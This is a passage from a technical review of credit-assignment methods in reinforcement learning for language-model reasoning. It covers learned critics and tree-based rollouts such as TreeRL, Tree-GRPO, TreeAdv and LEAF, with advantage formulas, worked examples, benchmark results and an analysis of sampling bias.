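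Cui and colleagues had to keep training π_φ on the policy's latest answers. When they trained it in advance and then stopped updating it, it started out more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones but became less accurate as the policy changed. This supports DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking, but it also shows that a PRM can keep up with the policy if it needs only outcome labels.

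In a direct comparison on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME scored 18.8 per cent on MATH500 after 1.2 hours, while VinePPO scored 18.4 per cent after 13.9 hours. The scores differ by only two problems, so the comparison mainly shows how much compute VinePPO's rollouts need. When PRIME training started from a base model without fine-tuning, improvement levelled off after about 50 updates, possibly because the answers had become less varied.

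### A critic in place of the final reward

Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, return to the learned critic that GRPO had removed. Their method, AC2, cuts an earlier answer at a random point and has the policy write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. A critic then predicts the final reward from the end of each continuation, and the advantage is

A_i = v_i − mean(v₁, …, v₁₆)

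where v_i is the critic's value, or the true reward if the answer is already complete. This is the λ = 0 setting, applied to long chunks instead of single tokens. When AC2 uses the critic, a continuation can stop before the answer is finished, so training generates less text.

The same language model acts as policy and critic. As critic, it reads the problem, the partial answer, and a correct solution if training has already found one, then outputs a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. AC2 uses the critic only on problems where the critic's recent error is small. On other problems, the continuations run to the end and get true rewards. Even where the critic is used, a quarter of the groups run to the end as a check.

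Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. GRPO's average score peaked at 18.5 per cent. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating answers and peaked at 20.6 per cent. That comparison excludes the computation used to call the critic and update the models, so the overall saving may be smaller. When only the best of 16 proofs was counted, the two methods levelled off at about the same score.

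In groups where the critic scored all 16 continuations, its average prediction was 0.18 above the average true reward after 40 updates, 0.02 below after 80, and 0.07 below after 160. AC2 subtracts the group mean, which removes errors shared by the whole group but not errors that differ between continuations. The critic's advantages had a correlation of only 0.39 with those from final rewards. Part of that disagreement comes from the final rewards, since a single outcome also depends on everything the policy writes after the chunk.

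AC2 therefore accepts some bias to reduce variance. Rollouts would avoid the bias, but running nine from the end of each continuation would add 144 rollouts per group, whereas the critic reads each text once and outputs one number. The safeguards were necessary. When Wen and colleagues used the critic on every problem as soon as its average error was low enough, the score fell from 13.6 to 13.1 per cent over ten updates. A version that still checked each problem reached 15.3 per cent. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6 per cent and then fell to 13.6, although this run also changed where answers could be cut.

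### What follows from DeepSeek's report

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a strong base model, reliable answer checks and millions of attempts can produce excellent reasoning without step values. This result is much weaker evidence that step values can't help. The team says in the supplement that its failures with process reward models and tree search don't rule out either approach. Its three reasons for abandoning tree search concern a design with a limit on how far each node can be extended and a learned value model, and independent rollouts need neither.

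A serious objection to rollouts is the amount of compute they use. For an answer with 150 steps, nine rollouts per step would generate as much text as about 675 complete answers. With the same compute, GRPO could sample 16 answers to each of 42 more questions. Step values would have to improve learning enough to make up for not training on those questions. That is unlikely if they cover every step of every answer, but more plausible if they cover a few important points.

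AC2 partly overcomes the third difficulty DeepSeek listed, the value model. A critic can be accurate enough to train on when it evaluates long chunks and is given a correct solution. The poor results with shorter chunks suggest that fine-grained values are still hard to learn. Wen and colleagues propose using such a critic in an AlphaGo-style tree search, but they haven't tested this.

Outcome training also left room for improvement in smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outcomes for more than 10,000 updates scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent. Better credit assignment might close some of that gap, though the stronger model's worked answers also contain methods that the smaller one might never find. DeepSeek does not report a direct test, which would train the same base model twice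 with equal compute and use part of the compute in one run to estimate step values through search.

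## TreeRL and Tree-GRPO: branching rollouts during reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's abandoned tree search depended on a value model that proved hard to train. In 2025 and 2026, several teams brought trees back into reinforcement learning, usually without a value model. The policy writes some complete answers, then writes new endings from points partway through them. A program checks every finished answer and assigns each point in the tree the average result of the answers that continue from it. The differences between these averages serve as advantages.

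Most of these systems also don't use UCT, because each of its steps depends on earlier results and language models generate text most efficiently when they produce many answers in parallel. *DeepSearch* (2025) is an exception and runs Monte Carlo tree search during training.

A tree requires less generated text than separate solutions because its branches share their opening steps. Suppose a solution has four steps and the policy generates two versions of every next step. The tree then contains 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 steps and ends in 16 finished solutions. Generating 16 solutions separately would take 64 steps.

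### TreeRL: branching where the policy is unsure

In *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes six complete solutions to each problem. A program then finds the two tokens in each solution to which the policy gave the lowest probability, ignoring those near the end. The policy writes two new endings from the point just before each of these tokens. Each solution becomes a tree with five leaves, for a total of 30 finished solutions. The forks often fall at mathematical symbols or at words such as "Since", "But" and "wait", where the argument may take a new direction.

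A state's value is the share of correct solutions among the leaves below it. TreeRL uses this value in two differences:

global advantage = V(s) − V(root)

local advantage = V(s) − V(parent of s)

V(root) is the average over all solutions to the problem across the six trees. The program adds the two advantages and divides the sum by √n, where n is the number of leaves below the state. Without this division, an opening that appears in many solutions would dominate the update.

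In a tree with four leaves, the policy writes two openings, A and B, and finishes each one twice. Only the first ending of A is correct, so V(root) is 0.25.

| Segment | Value | Global | Local | Sum | Sum / √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Opening B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| A, first ending (right) | 1 | +0.75 | +0.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
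| A, second ending (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| B, either ending (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

GRPO would give every token in the three wrong solutions the same advantage, −0.58. TreeRL rewards opening A even in the solution that later goes wrong, and it penalizes A's second ending more than B's endings because A's second ending failed after a good opening.

The new information comes from the local advantage, which compares a segment with the alternatives from the same point. The global advantage gives a shared opening the same average credit as the final rewards alone. Opening A appears in two solutions, whose rewards differ from the average by +0.75 and −0.25. Training on only those rewards would give A an average credit of +0.25, which is also its global advantage. Averaging the credit over the copies of a shared opening doesn't change the total update,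 at least until PPO's limit on large changes takes effect.

### What TreeRL gained, and from what

Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with training on 16 independent solutions per problem, scored only by their final answers. They chose 16 because generating that many takes about as much text as the 30 solutions in the trees. In a separate test of the sampling methods, the trees used 12 per cent more text.

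Average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 41.6 to 44.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, from 27.2 to 29.3 for GLM4-9B, and from 64.5 to 65.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ablations used the Qwen model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Solutions trained on, per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions, final rewards | 16 | 41.6% |
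| TreeRL | 30 | 44.5% |
| TreeRL without the division by √n | 30 | 42.6% |
| TreeRL with the global advantage only | 30 | 43.2% |
| TreeRL on a subset of its solutions | 16 | 41.3% |

TreeRL had no lead when both methods trained on 16 solutions, so its gain in this experiment depended on getting nearly twice as many training solutions from a similar amount of generated text. The extra solutions add computation because the model has to process them during the update. As explained above, the row with only the global advantage is close to training on final rewards with the same 30 solutions, so the local advantage seems to have added about 1.3 points.

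The trees also found right answers more often than independent sampling did. On 500 olympiad-level problems, at least one of a tree's 30 solutions was right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for 16 independent solutions. Placing the forks at random gave 54.8 per cent, so about half of the improvement came from branching itself and half from branching at uncertain tokens. Ordinary MCTS did worse than independent sampling with the same compute.

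Generating the same number of tokens took about twice as long as with independent solutions, because the second round can't start until the first has finished.

### Tree-GRPO: branching between an agent's actions

In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to agents that answer questions with a search engine. In their method, Tree-GRPO, each node is a whole step, consisting of the agent's reasoning, its query and the search results. Searching changes nothing in the outside world, so the program can return to an earlier step just by restoring the text.

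The agent first makes M complete attempts at a question, which become M trees. The program then picks N steps at random in each tree, and the agent continues from each of them to a new answer. It can repeat this for L rounds. A continuation from a random step costs about half as much as a complete attempt, so the total cost, measured in complete attempts, is

cost ≈ M + M × L × N / 2

(The published formula omits the M in the second term, but the budgets in the paper's tables include it.) Two trees, each with two extra branches, use the same budget as four complete attempts but produce six. Adding more branches to the same trees raises this ratio from 1.5 towards 2, but the attempts then share more and more text.

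Tree-GRPO computes GRPO's advantage twice for each attempt, once against the other attempts in its tree and once against all attempts at the question, and adds the results. Suppose three attempts in one tree get rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and three in another get 0, 0 and 1. Each success in the first tree has an advantage of 0.71 + 1 = 1.71, while the success in the second has 1.41 + 1 = 2.41. The success in the second tree gets more credit because the other attempts from the same beginning failed.

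Tree-GRPO still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't score steps explicitly. The step-level signal appears when the program adds up the updates. Advantages within a tree sum to zero, so the updates roughly cancel for steps that all its attempts share, leaving those for steps after the forks. Ji and colleagues show that when outcomes are simply wins or losses, the within-tree update has the same form as DPO on pairs of steps, except for each pair's weight.

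### Results at equal budgets

The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's average percentage of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions that need facts from several passages. For the two larger budgets, the tree column shows the result for the best tree shape that Ji and colleagues tried.

| Training budget per question, in complete attempts | Independent attempts | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
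| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Trees with a budget of 4 beat independent attempts with a budget of 16. At equal budgets, the gap is widest at 2, where both independent attempts often get the same reward and so give GRPO no training signal.

Tree-GRPO's gain over GRPO varied with the model. At a budget of 4, it was 7.8 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.4 with the 7-billion model and 3.5 with the 14-billion model. With the largest model, GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also uses independent attempts, came within 1.1 points of Tree-GRPO. On questions that usually need only one search, the trees were shallow and the average gain over GRPO ranged from 0.6 to 4.1 points across the five models.

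An ablation at a budget of 4 separates the effect of extra attempts from that of step-level comparison. Tree sampling with the ordinary GRPO advantage scored 33.8, 2.0 points above independent attempts. Adding the within-tree comparison raised the score by another 3.0 points. Using the within-tree comparison alone made training collapse, because the average over three attempts per tree was too noisy. With seven attempts per tree, the within-tree comparison worked alone and scored 34.6, while combining it with the ordinary advantage scored 36.4.

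Forking at random tokens instead of between steps lowered the score to 22.2, below the 31.8 for independent attempts. Ji and colleagues suggest that a fork in the middle of a query has no clear purpose. The result shows that forking in the wrong places can work worse than not forking. It doesn't contradict TreeRL, which forked at uncertain tokens and was applied to written mathematics.

The trained agents also searched more, averaging 3.0 tool calls per question, compared with 2.4 after training on independent attempts. This probably helped on questions that need several searches.

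### Sixteen leaves are worth fewer than sixteen rollouts

The tree with 30 steps has 16 leaves, but solutions that share an opening tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose each of the four steps contributes equally to the uncertainty about the outcome. Two solutions that share k steps then have a correlation of k/4, and the average over all pairs is 0.18. By the formula used earlier for OmegaPRM's labels, the 16 leaves are worth

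16 / (1 + 15 × 0.183) = 4.3

independent rollouts as an estimate of the policy's success rate on the problem. If that rate is 0.5, the standard error is 0.24, while 16 separate rollouts would give 0.125. The text in the tree would also have paid for seven and a half separate solutions, with a standard error of 0.18. For the root value alone, the tree is therefore a waste of compute.

The loss depends on which steps create the uncertainty in the outcome. The 16 leaves behave almost like 16 separate rollouts if the outcome depends almost entirely on the last step, but like only two if the first step decides it.

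The tree is worth the compute further down, where it has 8 leaves below each first step, 4 below each second step and 2 below each third step. Running the same number of independent rollouts from the question and from the state after each of these steps would take at least 160 steps. Comparisons near the bottom are still rough, because a value estimated from two leaves can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

An error in the root value shifts every global advantage for that problem by the same amount but does not change the local advantages below the first fork. TreeRL and Tree-GRPO grow several trees from the same question, which reduces the error because the trees' openings are independent.

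### More openings or more continuations

A developer can spend a fixed budget on more openings or on more continuations from each opening. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, analyse this choice for K openings with M continuations each. They normalise the openings' average rewards as GRPO does, and find that as K grows, the variance of one opening's advantage approaches

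σ² / (M × τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the reward among continuations of that opening, and τ² is the variance of the true success rates across openings. Increasing the number of openings, K, improves the baseline but can't remove all the noise, because each opening still has only M noisy results of its own. Increasing M reduces the noise in proportion to 1/M.

Suppose half of the openings have a success rate of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. Then σ² is 0.21, τ² is 0.04, and the true advantages are +1 and −1. With one continuation per opening, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.3, more than twice the size of the advantage. It falls to 1.15 with 4 continuations and 0.57 with 16. The formula is an approximation for large M. With M = 1, GRPO's denominator would also include the noise, which would shrink the signal and the noise by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged.

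Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling several continuations may be necessary for accurate advantages in GRPO without a value model. That is true of the advantage of a single opening, but training averages over all the openings in a batch, so the noise in the whole update also falls as K grows. Leaving normalisation aside, the variance of the update is roughly proportional to

(τ² + σ²/M) / K

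With the figures above, 16 openings with one continuation each give 0.016, and 4 openings with four continuations each give 0.023, so separate openings are better for the same number of finished answers. Extra continuations make sense when they take much less compute than new openings.

Adding continuations took less time than adding openings in the paper's experiments, where the policy wrote its reasoning once and then completed it four times. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, a training step took 111 seconds with 4 openings and one continuation each, 133 seconds with 4 openings and four continuations each (4 × 4), and 225 seconds with 16 openings and one continuation each (16 × 1). Multiplying these times by the variances above makes 4 × 4 slightly more efficient than 16 × 1.

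Accuracy on GSM8K was 70.6 per cent with 4 × 4, 65.1 with 16 × 1 and 62.5 with 4 × 1. On competition problems, a second model, Qwen3-4B, scored almost the same with 4 × 4 (18.1 per cent) as with 16 × 1 (17.9 per cent), but each step took only 55 per cent as long with 4 × 4, so the evidence for a saving in time is firmer than the evidence for a gain in accuracy.

The analysis assumes that the openings are independent, but nodes in the same tree are not. Experiments with deeper trees suggest a compromise between the number of trees and the amount of branching in each. At a budget of 16 attempts, Tree-GRPO scored 37.3 with four trees and five extra branches in each, but 35.3 with two trees and eleven extra branches in each.

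In *TreeAdv*, Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that the best shape also depends on the model. They divided 16 solutions among one, two or four trees. A single tree worked best for a model trained to follow instructions, while four trees worked best for a base model, probably because it needed more variety in how its solutions began.

### Four other methods compared

TreeAdv forks where the policy's next-token probabilities are most spread out, then gives each token the average GRPO advantage of the solutions that contain it. With 16 finished solutions per problem in both cases, it raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy without extended reasoning from 46.2 to 49.4 per cent on ten benchmarks. As with TreeRL's global advantage, averaging over copies of a shared token hardly changes the total update, so most of the gain probably comes from which solutions the tree contains. Cao and colleagues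 reported each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, which can exaggerate small differences.

*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) branches eight ways every 384 tokens, up to three levels deep. Accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. But such a tree can contain 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 segments, while GRPO's eight solutions contain at most 24, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient.

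TreeRPO fixes a problem with applying GRPO's formula to averaged rewards. GRPO divides each value's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so sibling values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 get the same advantages, although they don't differ meaningfully. TreeRPO divides by μ(1 − μ) instead, where μ is the mean, which gives advantages of ±2 for the first set and ±0.04 for the second.

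*TREEPS-RAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of step-level credit. Its search agent explores about eight actions at each level of the tree, and training uses eight attempts per question, the same number as the GRPO baseline. It uses the same advantages as TreeRL. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 49.1 per cent over seven sets of questions, compared with 47.7 per cent for GRPO on independent attempts.

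When Zhang and colleagues kept the trees but used ordinary GRPO advantages, the average fell to 46.7. Here the trees alone brought no benefit, and the step advantages added 2.3 points. Part of that gain comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, where the full method answered eight more correctly. Excluding Bamboogle, the step advantages added 1.6 points, and trees with ordinary advantages scored the same as independent attempts.

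*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) samples eight ordinary answers without branching, then groups those that are identical up to a chosen token. It averages the rewards in each group and uses the groups to compute advantages as TreeRL does. This requires no extra generated text or second round of sampling. On speech question answering and speech translation, LEAF beat GRPO by 1.9 to 8.7 points on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

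The method needs answers that start with exactly the same words. Answers often did so in these tasks, where they typically ran to 15 to 30 tokens after training. The method would be much harder to apply to long reasoning. If two solutions agreed on each successive token 90 per cent of the time, they would share their first 10 tokens in 35 per cent of cases, but their first 100 in only about one case in 38,000.

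### How the choice of branches can bias the update

PPO and GRPO assume that the policy chose every step in the training data, so each step appears about as often as its probability implies. Some trees violate this assumption. For example, TreeAdv samples *distinct* next tokens at a fork, so an unlikely token can get as many branches as a likely one.

Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both lead to success equally often. The tree contains one branch for each. The problem is going well at this point, so both branches have an advantage of +0.2 over the average solution. For a token with probability π that makes up a share q of the branches, the update changes the token's score (the number from which the model computes its probability) in proportion to

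0.2 × (q − π)

This is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +0.08 for the unlikely token and −0.08 for the likely one, so training pushes their probabilities closer together even though neither token is better. With ordinary sampling, q equals π on average and the effect cancels out. The same cancellation lets GRPO work with one reward per answer. If the model were doing badly on the problem, training would instead make the unlikely token even less likely.

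Local advantages avoid this error because two equally good branches both get 0. If one branch is better, the update still favours it, but how strongly depends on how often the tree sampled it.

Choosing forks after seeing the text can also distort the values. TreeRL branches at tokens that the policy had considered unlikely, and the original solution, which contains the unlikely token, stays in the average. Suppose the policy picks a poor continuation 5 per cent of the time, with a success rate of 0.2, and otherwise succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The true value of the state is 0.58. If the original solution took the poor continuation and the policy then writes two new endings, the average of the three will be

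(0.2 + 0.58 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.45

Averaging only the new endings would remove this bias but leave two samples instead of three. This fix is not possible in LEAF, which generates no new endings. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that their value estimates are unbiased for a fixed opening, but LEAF selects the openings to evaluate after seeing which tokens were surprising.

TreePS-RAG distorts its value estimates in a different way when it discards similar searches. If seven of eight queries retrieve nearly the same passages and the eighth retrieves something else, the program may keep one query of each kind and give each four continuations. Suppose the common query leads to success 60 per cent of the time and the rare one 20 per cent. The policy's value is then about 0.55, but the tree's average will be about 0.40. Covering more possibilities can still be worth some bias. When Zhang and colleagues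 instead chose which queries to keep at random, accuracy fell by about one point.

Tree-GRPO largely avoids these errors by picking its branch points at random. Each attempt is then close to an ordinary sample from the policy, though attempts in the same tree are correlated. UCT would instead fill the training data with successes that the policy would rarely reach on its own.

A program can correct for uneven sampling by weighting each branch by its probability under the policy divided by its share of the samples. In the two-token example, the weights would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which would remove the false push. But the unlikely branch would then count for very little, and finding and testing such branches is one of the main reasons to build a tree.
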